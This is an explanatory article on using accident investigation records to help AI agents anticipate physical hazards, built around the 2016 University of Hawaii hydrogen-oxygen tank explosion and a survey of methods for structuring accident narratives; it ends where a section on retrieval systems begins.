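# Can AI agents learn to anticipate physical hazards from accident investigations?

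## What accident investigations record and what they leave out

Accident investigators try to find out how an unwanted event happened, usually to prevent another. Chemistry, aviation, construction and most other dangerous trades have built up a large written record of investigation reports, incident databases and logs of near misses. Researchers who use such a collection as data call it an accident corpus. Nobody has time to read the whole record, and the people who most need a given report often do not know that it exists. This is why there is interest in whether software could learn from the record and then point out what might go wrong in a procedure that is new to it.

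The software is mostly a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise and draft. An agent is a language model that also plans and carries out steps with tools or equipment. Engineers have two main ways to give either one knowledge of accidents. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in the corpus and adds them to the model's input before it answers, leaving the model itself unchanged. In fine-tuning, engineers change the model by training it further on chosen examples, such as past accidents paired with their causes.

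Both methods depend on what investigators wrote down. One laboratory accident, which they documented in unusual detail, gives a good idea of what they record.

### The explosion at the University of Hawaii

On March 16, 2016, a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded in a basement laboratory of the Hawaii Natural Energy Institute, part of the University of Hawaii at Mānoa. A postdoctoral researcher lost her lower right arm, suffered burns to her face and temporarily lost her hearing. The explosion caused about $800,000 in damage, according to UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)*. The university hired an outside team to investigate the cause. The team's report, the UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016), has two volumes, one on the physics and one on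 the institution.

The laboratory grew bacteria that store a material useful for bioplastics and live on a mixture of three gases, usually 70% hydrogen, 20% oxygen and 10% carbon dioxide. For years the lab had fed its bioreactors from separate cylinders, so the gases met only in the stream flowing towards the culture. This wasted gas, and the new researcher's job was to develop a closed system. The first proposal her supervisor sent her kept oxygen in a separate line. After she arrived in October 2015, the team decided instead to mix all three gases beforehand in one 13-gallon (50-litre) tank, which held enough for three days of an experiment.

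The team bought an inexpensive steel tank made for compressed air. The manufacturer's instructions restricted it to dry air and warned against flammable gases. The team thought about pressure instead, and never filled the tank above about 117 pounds per square inch, which was within its limit of 140. The researcher filled it eleven times between the beginning of February and March 16, always with a mixture in the explosive range. A technician who replaced its leaking seals assumed it would hold air, and told the investigators he would not have worked on it if he had known about the hydrogen. A university safety inspector visited in January, when the tank was already in the lab, and noted only problems with documentation. The inspector's checklist had two questions about storing gas cylinders and none about using them.

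There had been warnings. In notes for a meeting on October 21, 2015, the researcher mentioned papers that advised keeping oxygen below an explosion limit of roughly 4 to 7%, and asked about higher levels, "are they safe to scale up?" She also asked whether she should write a risk assessment. The investigators found no answers to these questions, and no further safety concerns in her later notes. Some weeks before the explosion, she told her supervisor that she was getting electric shocks when she touched the tank or a smaller, one-gallon vessel in which the lab incubated petri dishes under the same gases.

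Then, on March 15, she pressed the on/off button of the digital pressure gauge on the small vessel and heard a crack, and the pressure dropped at once. When she opened the vessel, she smelled burning and found the dishes cracked and discoloured. The gas inside had ignited, but the steel had held. Her supervisor advised her not to use that vessel again. Nobody stopped work on the tank, which held the same kind of gas mixture and had a gauge of the same make. The next day she topped up the tank with oxygen, reached over it and pressed the button to switch the gauge off. The tank detonated with the energy of about 70 grams of TNT.

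The investigators attributed the ignition to static electricity. Nobody had grounded the tank, and its paint was such a good insulator that any charge on it stayed there. Charge could also build up on the researcher. In the investigators' account, charge passed between her and the tank when she touched the gauge's metal housing, causing a small discharge inside the gauge stem, next to the gas. Such discharges carry about 1 to 10 millijoules, while hydrogen needs only 0.02 millijoules to ignite under favorable conditions. People begin to feel a shock at around 1 millijoule, so every shock the researcher felt in those weeks had at least fifty times the energy needed to ignite hydrogen.

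Static is the best-supported explanation for the explosion, partly because the investigators could rule out most of the others. They bought an identical tank and gauge, and an engineer charged to 4,000 volts pressed the button. Nothing happened until he also touched the metal housing. They found no stray current in the gauge's electronics and no leak through which gas could have reached the electronics. But they got to the scene thirteen days late, after a cleaning company and a structural engineer had been through it. They could not interview the injured researcher, and the university's lawyers did not allow them to cut anything open. They could not raise a noticeable charge by shuffling on a carpet in humid Honolulu, and they did not explain some apparently charred tape on the gauge stem. The composition of the gas is also uncertain. The investigators give 55% hydrogen and 38% oxygen as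 the mixture that exploded, but their table lists these figures for the previous fill, and nobody had analysed the last one.

The usual safety terms fit this case fairly well. A hazard is a condition or source of energy that can cause injury or damage, whether or not it ever does, so the stored mixture was a hazard from the first fill. A failure mode is a specific way in which equipment, a procedure or a person's action can go wrong. The tank had several possible failure modes: a static discharge through the gauge, friction heating in a half-open valve, or a particle striking metal in fast-flowing gas. A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits the harm a hazard can do. The tank had a relief valve, which protects against overfilling but not against detonation. It had no grounding wire and no blast barrier in front of it.

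A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the crack on March 15. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety uses a stricter definition in its second volume that also excludes property damage, so the crack might not count because of the broken dishes. The accident mechanism is the causal chain from initial conditions to harm, described without the particular site and materials. In this case, the mechanism is roughly that people store a fuel and an oxidiser together in a closed, ungrounded vessel, charge accumulates, somebody handles the vessel and gives the charge a path, and the spark ignites the mixture. Stated this way, the lesson can apply to a cylinder of other gases in another country. Researchers use "transfer" to mean applying the lesson correctly where the setting, equipment or materials differ.

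Organisational causes lie behind the mechanism. They are the features of an institution that let a hazard arise or go unnoticed, and the second volume is mostly about them. The university had no formal risk assessment for work with explosive gases. The lab's printed copy of the campus safety plan dated from 2003. A sample procedure for hydrogen, which should have set out the dangers, prohibited flames in the room but did not mention static. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety identified the root cause as a failure to recognise how dangerous a tank of this mixture was, and particularly criticised the failure to manage changes. The lab had switched from an open system to a closed one and from separate gases to a premixed tank, and in February 2016 it had replaced the small vessel's mechanical gauge with a digital one, all without anyone examining the combined effect.

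### What anticipating it would have required

Suppose someone had shown the plan to a colleague or a language model in November 2015 and asked what could go wrong. Several quite different answers could count as anticipating the accident.

The easiest hazard to anticipate is that a tank full of hydrogen and oxygen can explode. This takes no accident record, because any current language model can recite the textbook fact that hydrogen burns at concentrations from 4 to 75% in air and up to 95% in oxygen. It is hardly a non-obvious hazard, meaning one that a competent reader of the procedure would probably miss because no single step looks dangerous. The investigators believed that other members of the institute would have objected if they had reviewed the protocol. They may be right, but they formed this belief after the explosion, and the three researchers in the lab all knew that such mixtures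 were hazardous and carried on. The researchers seem to have lacked an occasion to apply what they knew. A model would not have helped unless somebody had thought to show it the new design.

Connecting the shocks and the crack in the small vessel to the big tank is harder. It requires a rough idea of ignition energies, and noticing that the two vessels had the same mixture, the same make of gauge and no grounding. An accident corpus might well help here, because an earlier case is a reason to take an odd noise seriously. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety lists several. In 2010 hydrogen filled a laboratory chamber at the University of Missouri by mistake and exploded, injuring four people. A public website of hydrogen lessons held 216 further incidents. The most instructive case may be one that a search for "hydrogen" would not find, because it involved other gases. In 1988 a cylinder of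 silane and nitrous oxide travelled more than 3,000 miles without igniting, then exploded in New Jersey when somebody opened the valve to dispose of the contents, killing three people. Much as in Hawaii, a premixed fuel and oxidiser had not ignited under rough handling but exploded during a routine operation.

The spark's exact route, through a hand on the gauge housing, is the hardest answer to predict. Probably nobody could have named it in advance. Preventing the accident didn't require that, because so many things can ignite this mixture that the investigators considered a detonation "bound to occur". If a test of foresight based on old accidents uses the official cause as its answer key, a reviewer who wrote "do not store this mixture" gets a worse mark than one who wrote "static discharge through the gauge", although following the first answer would have saved the researcher's arm.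 A model that names the gauge may also have been trained on the published report, a problem known as contamination.

### The records and their authors

The Hawaii report is at the rich end of what exists. Most accidents get far less, and different bodies write for different purposes.

| Record | Who writes it | What brings an event in | What an entry holds | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigation reports | The board's investigators | A serious chemical release that the board chooses to investigate | Full narrative, physical evidence, organisational causes, recommendations | Well over 100 since 1998 |
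| CSB incident report volumes | The board's staff, largely from company information | A release that the owner must report by law | A short summary with consequences and probable cause | 26 events in Volume 1, 13 in Volume 4 |
| US workplace fatality investigations | Government safety inspectors | A death or a multiple-casualty event | A short abstract and coded fields | Tens of thousands |
| US severe injury reports | Employers | A hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye | A few sentences and coded fields | Roughly 10,000 a year |
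| US aviation accident reports | Federal accident investigators | A civil aircraft accident | From a page or two up to book length, with a probable cause | Tens of thousands |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA | Pilots, controllers and crew, voluntarily | Anything the writer thinks worth telling | A first-person account and analysts' codes | About two million received |
| University incident databases | Safety offices and laboratory staff | Local rules or goodwill | From one line to several pages | No national count |
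| Chemical Safety Library | Chemists who volunteer an incident | A reaction that went wrong or nearly did | Chemicals, conditions, what happened | A small, growing collection |

The Department of Energy also keeps a large corpus for its own sites, and hospitals have records of injuries that never reach a safety agency.

Long accident reports are much rarer than short ones, which makes it harder to train or test a model. A chemical board report explains why a valve was in the wrong position and why nobody noticed. An employer's severe injury entry often says only that a worker was cleaning a machine and lost a fingertip. A model can learn a good deal from ten thousand such entries about which machines sever fingers, but little about why the guard was off, so the entries would be of little help with an unfamiliar machine.

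The CSB's short volumes fall in between. Since 2020 a federal rule has required owners to notify the board within eight hours of an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages property. The board cannot send a team to each of these, so it has begun to publish brief reports on the ones it did not investigate in full. These reports widen the range of equipment and chemicals on record, but they rely a good deal on the company's own account of the causal chain.

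Records of university accidents are especially sparse. When the CSB studied a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University in which a graduate student lost three fingers, it could gather preliminary information on only 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001. The Pistoia Alliance, a consortium of life-science companies, started the Chemical Safety Library in 2017 to improve the record through sharing, and CAS, a chemical information service, now hosts it. The library's entries deal with particular reactions, so it suits a chemist who wants to know whether two reagents are dangerous together. It is less suited to describing a hazard such as a compressed-air tank full of hydrogen and oxygen.

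Gaps between the collections also leave out some accidents. The Hawaii researcher's injury was an amputation, which the federal severe injury file records only in states where the federal agency enforces the rules. Hawaii has its own enforcement agency, so the file doesn't cover the injury.

### The Chemical Safety Board in late 2026

Much of the detailed record of chemical accidents in the United States depends on the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a small agency whose funding is debated every year. Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it began work in 1998. It investigates accidents, publishes its findings and makes recommendations. TribLive reported that it has just over 40 employees and no enforcement power, though companies tend to follow its guidance.

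The White House wants to close the Chemical Safety Board, whose *Budget Request FY 2027* includes the President's proposal to eliminate the agency's funding. Earlier budget requests under President Trump had proposed this five times, and Congress had never agreed, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Congress provided $14 million for fiscal year 2026, and the House Appropriations Committee Republicans announced in *Advancing American Strength* (2026) that the President had signed the act on January 23.

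The President cannot legally abolish the board alone. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explained that the board exists by statute, so disbanding it would take a change in the law. Congress could still defund it, as the budget requests propose.

The board's funding for fiscal year 2027 was still undecided in early December 2026. The House bill would give it $8 million, a cut of $6 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its Interior and Environment bill, which normally funds the board, on November 12. A stopgap law extends current spending through December 11, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*, and should keep the board funded at about its 2026 level until then. The low House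 figure may not be a good guide to the final amount. A year earlier, the House started from $8.2 million and the Senate from $14.4 million, and the outcome was close to the Senate's number.

The board has kept working despite the proposal to close it, and in September 2026 it published its findings on an explosion at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports that someone inadvertently opened valves, flammable gas flowed backwards into a furnace's firebox, and the explosion caused $95 million in damage. Insurance Journal's *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters* (2026) appeared a month after a chemical leak in that state had killed two workers. If the board closed, its old reports would still be useful for training and retrieval, but nobody independent would write up accidents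 in new processes at that length, and those are the processes where foresight is most needed.

### What the records leave out

Many events never reach any record. The researcher told her supervisor and one colleague about the crack in the small vessel, and the report went no further. If the tank had held for another month, no database would contain the event. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety recommended that the university set up a process for reporting near misses promptly and without punishment. Aviation has had such a system for decades. Reports are voluntary and go to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an honest mistake in time. These protections are a large part of why the aviation collection holds millions of reports, while universities have no count of their near misses.

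Unreported events also differ from reported ones. People are less likely to report an event when it was embarrassing, when nothing broke, or when their workplace has no safety office. The reports a model learns from therefore over-represent bad outcomes at well-supervised workplaces.

The severity thresholds have a similar effect. In Hawaii, if the investigators are right, the same kind of ignition happened twice in two days. The first time, the gas burned without detonating and left the vessel intact, but the second ignition burst the tank. Only the second event would be severe enough for most official collections. But an agent in a laboratory would need to recognise events like the first, when there was still a day left to act.

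A further gap is the work that went well. Accident records count accidents, and almost nobody counts the times that people did the same thing safely. Without that number a learner cannot tell a cause from a habit. Write F for some feature of the work, say an ungrounded vessel. How much F multiplies the risk is then

[P(F | accident) ÷ P(not F | accident)] × [P(not F) ÷ P(F)].

An accident corpus can supply the first bracket but not the second, which depends on all the work that goes on, including the uneventful days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the explosions in a corpus involve ungrounded vessels, so the first bracket is 80/20, or 4. If 80% of all laboratories leave their vessels ungrounded, the second bracket is 20/80, or 1/4. The product is then 1, and on these figures grounding makes no difference. If only 20% of laboratories do, the second bracket is 4 and the product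 is 16. A model with only the corpus cannot tell which case is true.

The Hawaii case is unusual because the researcher's notebook provides a small count of this kind. The team filled the tank ten times without an explosion and took the process to be safe. If each fill carried the same independent chance p of an explosion, the probability of ten fills without one is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 26%. Ten safe fills were therefore compatible with a procedure that would cause an explosion one time in four, so a short safe history is weak evidence of safety, both for people and for a model that has their logbook.

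Hindsight distorts what investigators do record. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces, told some of them how it had ended, and asked how likely various endings had been. Those who were told an ending judged it more probable, and were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Accident investigators always know the outcome of the events they study. The researcher's question about scaling up looks ominous in the published report, but in her own notes it appeared among questions about gas pressures, the price of a flameproof lab coat and her training schedule.

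The same difficulty arises with the chemical tank that failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, in May 2026, killing 11 people. Ten months earlier, an inspection contractor had called the tank "not fit for continued service", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). This may have been a strong warning, but to judge how strong, we would also need to know how many other tanks received such a verdict and did not fail. Finished reports are a poor test of whether a language model can anticipate hazards, because investigators have already separated the few facts that mattered from the many that did not. A model that can name the cause from such a report has solved a much easier problem than the one the researcher faced on March 15.

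Investigators also tend to find the causes they are equipped to find. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel, who compared eight investigation manuals in 2009, called this "what you look for is what you find". Hawaii may be an example. The Honolulu Fire Department looks for the origin of a fire, and it concluded that the gauge's electronics had made a spark and that the gauge was not rated for flammable gas. The state's workplace safety agency looks for breaches of its rules, and it found fifteen, with fines of up to $115,500, according to Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast*. Washington State University reports that the fine later fell to just over $69,000. The UC Center's team came from university safety work and emphasized risk assessment and culture.

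These accounts support different lessons. A learner would conclude from the fire department's account that the lab should have bought a gauge certified for flammable gas. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety concluded that the missing certification played no part in the ignition, because the charge came from outside the electronics. If so, a certified gauge with a metal housing might have allowed the same discharge. A model that has only one of the accounts may therefore give advice that would not have prevented the ignition. Counting causes across a whole corpus does not solve this problem, because the totals partly reflect who investigated.

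Near-miss databases also lose detail, because they sort events into categories so that people can search and count them. The event of March 15 might be coded as laboratory, pressure vessel, unexpected noise, no injury, equipment withdrawn from use. All of that would be true except perhaps the withdrawal, which is doubtful because investigators later found the vessel back in the incubator, under pressure, with cultures inside. But the record would omit the details that tied the event to the tank: the button, the make of gauge, the gas mixture, the sudden drop in pressure, and the shocks in the preceding weeks. Software can't recover these from the coded fields. Free text keeps more if the person filling in the form has time and knows what is relevant, but nobody in the lab knew that on March 15.

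### Whether a learner needs rates

Most of these gaps make it harder to estimate how often something happens, but one well-investigated case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. If static electricity has ignited a stored mixture of hydrogen and oxygen once, it can do so again, regardless of how many laboratories stored the mixture without an accident or how many accidents went unreported. Much of engineering safety is based on single cases like this.

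The reply is stronger when physics supports the case than when it depends on the investigators' judgment. A discharge that a person can barely feel has fifty times the energy needed to ignite hydrogen, so in the Hawaii case it matters little whether the spark really went through the gauge stem, as the team concluded. Claims about the effects of poor safety culture have no such independent support, so one would want many cases, including places with the same culture and no explosion.

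That reply does not help a reviewer decide which hazards to mention. The record contains thousands of mechanisms, and nearly every procedure involving pressure, heat or chemicals matches a fair number of them. A reviewer who lists every match has technically foreseen everything, but people will soon stop reading the lists. Ranking the matches takes some sense of how likely each one is, and estimating that requires the number of uneventful days, which the record leaves out. However, a very rough guess is enough when the harm is severe and the safeguard is cheap. In the Hawaii case, the cheapest safeguard was the separate oxygen line in the supervisor's first proposal.

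## Turning accident narratives into structured knowledge

Accident corpora are too large for anyone to read in full, so most people who work with them first convert each report into a more structured form, such as a list of attributes, a set of labeled facts, pairs of causes and effects, a graph, or hazards matched with safeguards. Each conversion discards part of the report.

### Attribute lists

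An attribute list is a form with fixed questions, such as which body part was injured or what type of equipment was involved. For a decade, software has been able to read a narrative and fill in one value per question fairly well. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (Yapi, Latouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 system by Tixier and colleagues that looked for 102 attributes in construction injury reports. For most attributes, it was over 95% accurate when compared with hand coding of the same reports. Systems of that generation relied on handmade rules and word lists, so they failed on wording that nobody had listed.

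Language models do not need the word lists. In the master's thesis *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Sahraoui (2025) used two OpenAI models to extract details such as site location and injury severity from reports by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The models also sorted the accidents into set categories, and Sahraoui used the frequency of each category as a measure of risk. But the reports leave out the days without accidents, so a type of accident may be common only because the task is common.

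A Japanese dataset shows what a list can lose. Inoue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safer Operations*, worked with three experienced managers of high-pressure gas safety, who coded 2,159 incidents by five attributes so that software could find similar ones. The University of Hawaii explosion also involved compressed gas, so it should fit their form better than most accidents would. It would come out roughly like this:

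| Attribute | Value for the Hawaii explosion |
|---|---|
| Type of gas | Flammable |
| Cause (equipment, human, external or other) | Equipment, if the gauge was at fault; debatable if it was static |
| Result | Explosion with human casualties |
| Time from cause to effect | Sudden, if the cause was the spark; long-term, if it was the decision to premix the gases |
| State of the equipment | Other |

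Most of this is defensible, but little of it would help anyone. The form has no place for the crack in the small vessel the day before, the shocks in the preceding weeks, or things that were absent, such as grounding. A corroded pipe that burst and burned a passing worker could get nearly the same five values, and a search would then return it as a close match.

The cause field is the weakest, because it holds only the explanation that was current when someone filled in the form. A form completed soon after the explosion would probably list a faulty gauge as the cause, the early explanation that Bussewitz reported in *Static electricity caused Hawaii lab explosion* (2016). The Japanese experts also disagreed fairly often about the right values. Their agreement was 0.54 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

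Lists are still good for counting and recombining factors. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) recombines the coded factors in pilots' reports to generate new scenarios.

### The same explosion as a graph

A knowledge graph stores a report as a set of links, each joining two things by a named relation. A person who had read the investigators' report could encode the Hawaii explosion in seven links:

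| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Team premixes hydrogen and oxygen | leads to | Explosive gas in a closed tank |
| Crack in a small vessel with the same gas and gauge | happens one day before | Researcher touches the tank's gauge |
| Charge on the tank or the researcher | leads to | Discharge inside the gauge stem |
| Researcher touches the tank's gauge | leads to | Discharge inside the gauge stem |
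| Discharge inside the gauge stem | ignites | Explosive gas in a closed tank |
| Separate oxygen line (absent) | would have prevented | Explosive gas in a closed tank |
| Grounding of tank and researcher (absent) | would probably have prevented | Charge on the tank or the researcher |

The graph keeps the order of events and two of the missing safeguards. It also makes the accident mechanism easier to separate from the site. Replacing "hydrogen and oxygen" with "a fuel and an oxidiser" makes the first link also fit the New Jersey cylinder of silane and nitrous oxide.

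The table doesn't show the investigators' uncertainty, because it uses "leads to" both for links they proved and for links they only thought likely. It also omits the ten fills that went well. The last two rows are hard for software to produce because they describe things that were absent. The investigators discussed grounding at length, but an employer's three-sentence injury report rarely mentions a safeguard that nobody installed.

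### Labelling each fact

Yapi and colleagues split French accident narratives into factual units, short stretches of text that each state one main fact, and labelled each unit with one of four roles. A work situation is an ordinary circumstance, such as a worker using a machine. An unfavourable condition is one that the narrative explicitly describes as bad, such as a defective machine. The other two roles are the accident event and its consequence. This method preserves most of the original wording, but the labels do not record which condition led to which event or the order in which things happened, which can differ from the order of the text. For example, one narrative in the study mentions a problem with an anchor only after describing how the anchor came loose.

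Most of the data came from EPICEA, an anonymised national database that the French occupational safety institute maintains for prevention. The construction part had 6,040 narratives and 42,244 units. The researchers trained their models only on this part, then tested them on three other collections: metallurgy (22,456 units), chemistry and plastics (6,157 units), and the internal reports of a company in industrial cleaning and related services (9,539 units). Two experts independently labelled every unit and agreed on 89% to 94% of them before discussing the rest.

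The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy. For each role, they took the share of its units that the model labelled correctly, then averaged the four shares:

balanced accuracy = ¼ × (share correct for situations + for conditions + for events + for consequences).

This stops a model from scoring well by favouring the most common role. A model that labelled everything a work situation would score 25% no matter how many work situations there were.

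They compared three approaches. The simplest counted words, giving more weight to distinctive ones. Another passed each unit through a small, frozen pretrained language model and trained a simple classifier on its output. The most thorough adapted the language model itself to the task. The figures below show balanced accuracy as a percentage. They cover the best classifier from the first two approaches and the standard form of adaptation, whose test results are averaged over ten training runs.

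| Approach | Construction (held-out narratives) | Metallurgy | Chemistry and plastics | Company reports | Average of the three new collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.9 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| Frozen language model | 86.3 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| Adapted language model | 91.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 85.7 |

Two more elaborate ways of adapting the model averaged 85.6% and 85.8%, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Word counts did surprisingly well, probably because a fact's vocabulary reveals much of its role. A word like "fracture", for example, marks a consequence in any trade.

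The company's reports were the hardest for every approach, and the frozen model did slightly worse on them than word counts did. The reports averaged about two units each, compared with seven in the national database, and rarely mentioned unfavourable conditions. Industry, reporting style and level of detail all changed at once, so the study does not show which of them caused the drop. The scores also do not reflect all the errors software made in splitting the narratives into units, because people corrected some of them before the test.

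The model had to identify the role of each piece of a narrative that already contained the accident, which is different from predicting one. Under the rule for unfavourable conditions, "fill the tank with hydrogen and oxygen" in the Hawaii laboratory's own protocol would count as a work situation, because nothing in the protocol called it dangerous. That label would be correct but useless as a warning. The study is good evidence that skill in sorting text carries over from building sites to metalworks, but it did not test whether lessons from building sites carry over too.

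The labels could still help an analyst collect, say, every unfavourable condition that preceded a fall. Yapi and colleagues recommend using the labels for this kind of assisted review, and state that the model does not infer unreported causes or assess whether safeguards worked.

### Extracting causes and effects

Cause-and-effect extraction finds the passages in a narrative that state causes and their effects. Each cause-effect pair captures one step in how the accident happened but omits most of the surrounding detail, including conditions that the writer did not present as causes.

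Inoue and colleagues provided an early test. Their experts marked 1,469 causes and 1,463 effects in 970 gas incidents. Of the 700 reports they set aside for training, only 467 contained both. The researchers scored systems by F1, which combines precision, the share of what a system reports that is correct, with recall, the share of the real items that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

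A small language model that the researchers trained on all 700 reports averaged 72% on a measure of word overlap, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT reached 63% when given one worked example. ChatGPT was better at identifying causes (75% against 66%) but much worse at identifying effects. These scores are now dated, but the task remains difficult because the same phrase can describe a cause or an effect. A leak, for example, is the effect of a loose flange and the cause of a fire. The annotation guide uses a sentence about static electricity igniting hydrogen as an example of an accident event, and the researchers counted accident events as effects. A search limited to causes would therefore miss that sentence, even though it contains most of the mechanism of the Hawaii accident.

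Later work uses stronger models to extract more detail. For *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two construction safety experts annotated 530 OSHA accident summaries with the accident type, the factors behind it and the exact words supporting each factor. The best model identified the accident type with an F1 of 98%, but the best average F1 for reproducing the supporting words exactly was 48%.

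Exact matching is strict, because a model loses the point if it includes one extra word. The same model in the same setting scored 76% on a looser measure that only required the key words to be present, though a passage much longer than necessary can pass that test. Only 2.4% of the model's errors were passages that did not appear in the report, while about half were real passages that the experts had not marked as evidence. The model had trouble picking out the facts that mattered even in a finished report, and a reviewer of a new procedure has to pick them out without knowing the outcome.

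### How accurate are automatic graphs?

A graph needs correct links as well as correct concepts, and links are harder to extract. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the extraction of both on 300 US aviation accident narratives, in which reviewers had marked 3,763 concepts and 467 directed links. A link counted only if the model got both ends, the direction and the type of relation right. SmolLM2, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, reached at most 32% F1 on concepts and 7% on links. In its best run on links, it proposed 281 and got 26 right.

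Formatting errors explain part of SmolLM2's poor results. Across all its runs, 41% of the links it produced broke the required format, often because it left one letter out of a label. Qwen3-8B, a larger model, did much better on a subset of 35 narratives, scoring 51% on concepts and 35% on links. But without a worked example in its instructions, it too found no correct links.

The reviewers also found causal links difficult to identify. Before they conferred, their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 on whether a narrative contained any link and 0.49 for hazards. When they later revised their annotations, the number of links nearly doubled, from 248 to 467. A low score against these annotations therefore partly reflects how much identifying a causal link depends on judgment.

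Some reported figures are much higher. Nanyonga and colleagues discuss a graph that Xiang and colleagues built from 343 aviation accident reports. In a sample of 50 reports, 95% to 96% of causes and at least 98% of relations were correct. These figures come from checking the model's output against the source text, so they measure something close to precision. A graph with a single correct link per report would score 100%. For hazard review, omissions matter at least as much as errors, and only recall measures them. In *Towards Harmonised Rail Safety Knowledge*, Sohi, Balan and colleagues scored completeness as well as accuracy when they extracted data from 354 European rail accident reports in several languages.

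Models can also add too many links. *InsightFlow* (2026) compared graphs that a language model and human annotators drew from 46 mental health sessions. Where a clinician might draw a chain from A to B to C, the model often added a direct arrow from A to C. Experts generally found the extra arrows plausible, and mental health is a very different subject from industrial accidents. But a direct arrow from A to C would matter in an accident graph, because it would imply that a safeguard at B is not enough to prevent C.

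### Pairs of hazard and safeguard

A list of hazards, each paired with the safeguard that controlled it or should have, comes closest to what a reviewer needs. The Hawaii report would yield static charge paired with grounding, premixed gas with a separate oxygen line, and detonation with a blast barrier. A reviewer can easily turn each pair into a question about a new procedure. Pairs can also transfer knowledge from one field to another. The Hawaii team was growing bacteria, and the UC Center for Laboratory Safety noted that blast barriers are common in chemistry laboratories that handle explosive materials but not in microbiology laboratories.

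Engineers already produce such pairs by hand. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines how each part of a process could deviate from its intended operation, and lists causes and safeguards. A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards on the lines between. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applied both to the same system and found them complementary. HAZOP supplied the material, and the bow-tie showed how the listed safeguards connected to the consequences.

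A plain list of pairs has this weakness too, and it loses the order of events. It can also make safeguards look independent when they are not. For example, a team that never thinks about ignition will probably leave out all three of the grounding, the blast barrier and the separate line.

The main obstacle is that there are few pairs. Only 5% of the reports that Nguyen and colleagues annotated mention missing or inadequate protective equipment, and 6% mention management failures. They had already excluded reports that did not explicitly describe a cause, so such details would probably be even rarer in an unfiltered collection. *HARNESS* (2025), a system for US Department of Energy sites, starts instead from a work plan and lists the hazards and controls missing from it.

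### Structure or the full text

The alternative is to skip the conversion and give a capable model the report itself. *Before the Action* (2026) does something close to this. It gives a model the detailed factual record of an incident in prose and asks for possible causes and weaknesses, with evidence. The model can then pick up details that no form has a field for, such as the make of a gauge.

Prose is also a compact way to record the important details of an accident. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers covered the Hawaii explosion in a short safety bulletin (AIChE, 2016). A few sentences are enough to describe the tank's intended use, the lack of grounding and the earlier static sparks, none of which the five-attribute form includes.

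Extraction errors also accumulate. If, for illustration, a program finds each link in a causal chain 80% of the time, independently of the others, it recovers a complete four-link chain only about 41% of the time (0.8^4). A model with the full text can at least reread it to check for missing links.

Better models will weaken this argument because they will make fewer extraction errors. Nanyonga and colleagues used small models, and the largest model Nguyen and colleagues tried, Llama 3.1 70B, is well behind the best models of late 2026. The error rates in both studies are therefore a poor guide to how a leading model would perform. But even a better model cannot record the missing safeguard in a form that has no field for it.

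The case for structure is stronger when the corpus is large. No model can take in tens of thousands of aviation reports at once, so something has to select the relevant ones, and counting or comparing cases requires consistent categories. Inoue and colleagues found that their search model often failed to match similar incidents involving different substances because it did not identify shared properties such as flammability. An attribute for the type of gas fixes this. A graph may also help with questions about a whole collection. In *KEO*, Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) added a graph to a retrieval system for aviation maintenance records and built a test with questions about both the whole dataset and particular maintenance tasks.

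None of these studies settles whether a model reviewing procedures for hazards does better with full accident reports or structured versions of them. A direct test would give one model unfamiliar procedures with known hazards and compare how many it finds with the full reports, with only the structured version, and with neither. Until someone runs this test, it makes sense to use the structured version as an index and let the model read the original passages. *SafeSceneReason* (2026) records where in the investigation report each piece of its evidence graphs came from, which such an index requires.

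Such a trail also needs checking. Nanyonga and colleagues asked SmolLM2 to quote its evidence word for word, and at best 59% of its quotations appeared in the narrative. Software can catch the rest automatically. Genuine quotations that do not support the claim beside them are harder to catch, and the study did not measure how often they occurred.

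## Retrieving past accidents when a procedure is planned

The Hawaii researchers knew that their gas mixture was dangerous but had no occasion to apply that knowledge. A search of past accidents whenever someone plans a job would create that occasion. Staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built such a system, *HARNESS*, for US Department of Energy sites. A planner submits a work plan, the system searches 65,107 safety records from 1990 to 2024 for related events, and a language model writes a report on the hazards and safeguards the plan leaves out.

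### How the search works

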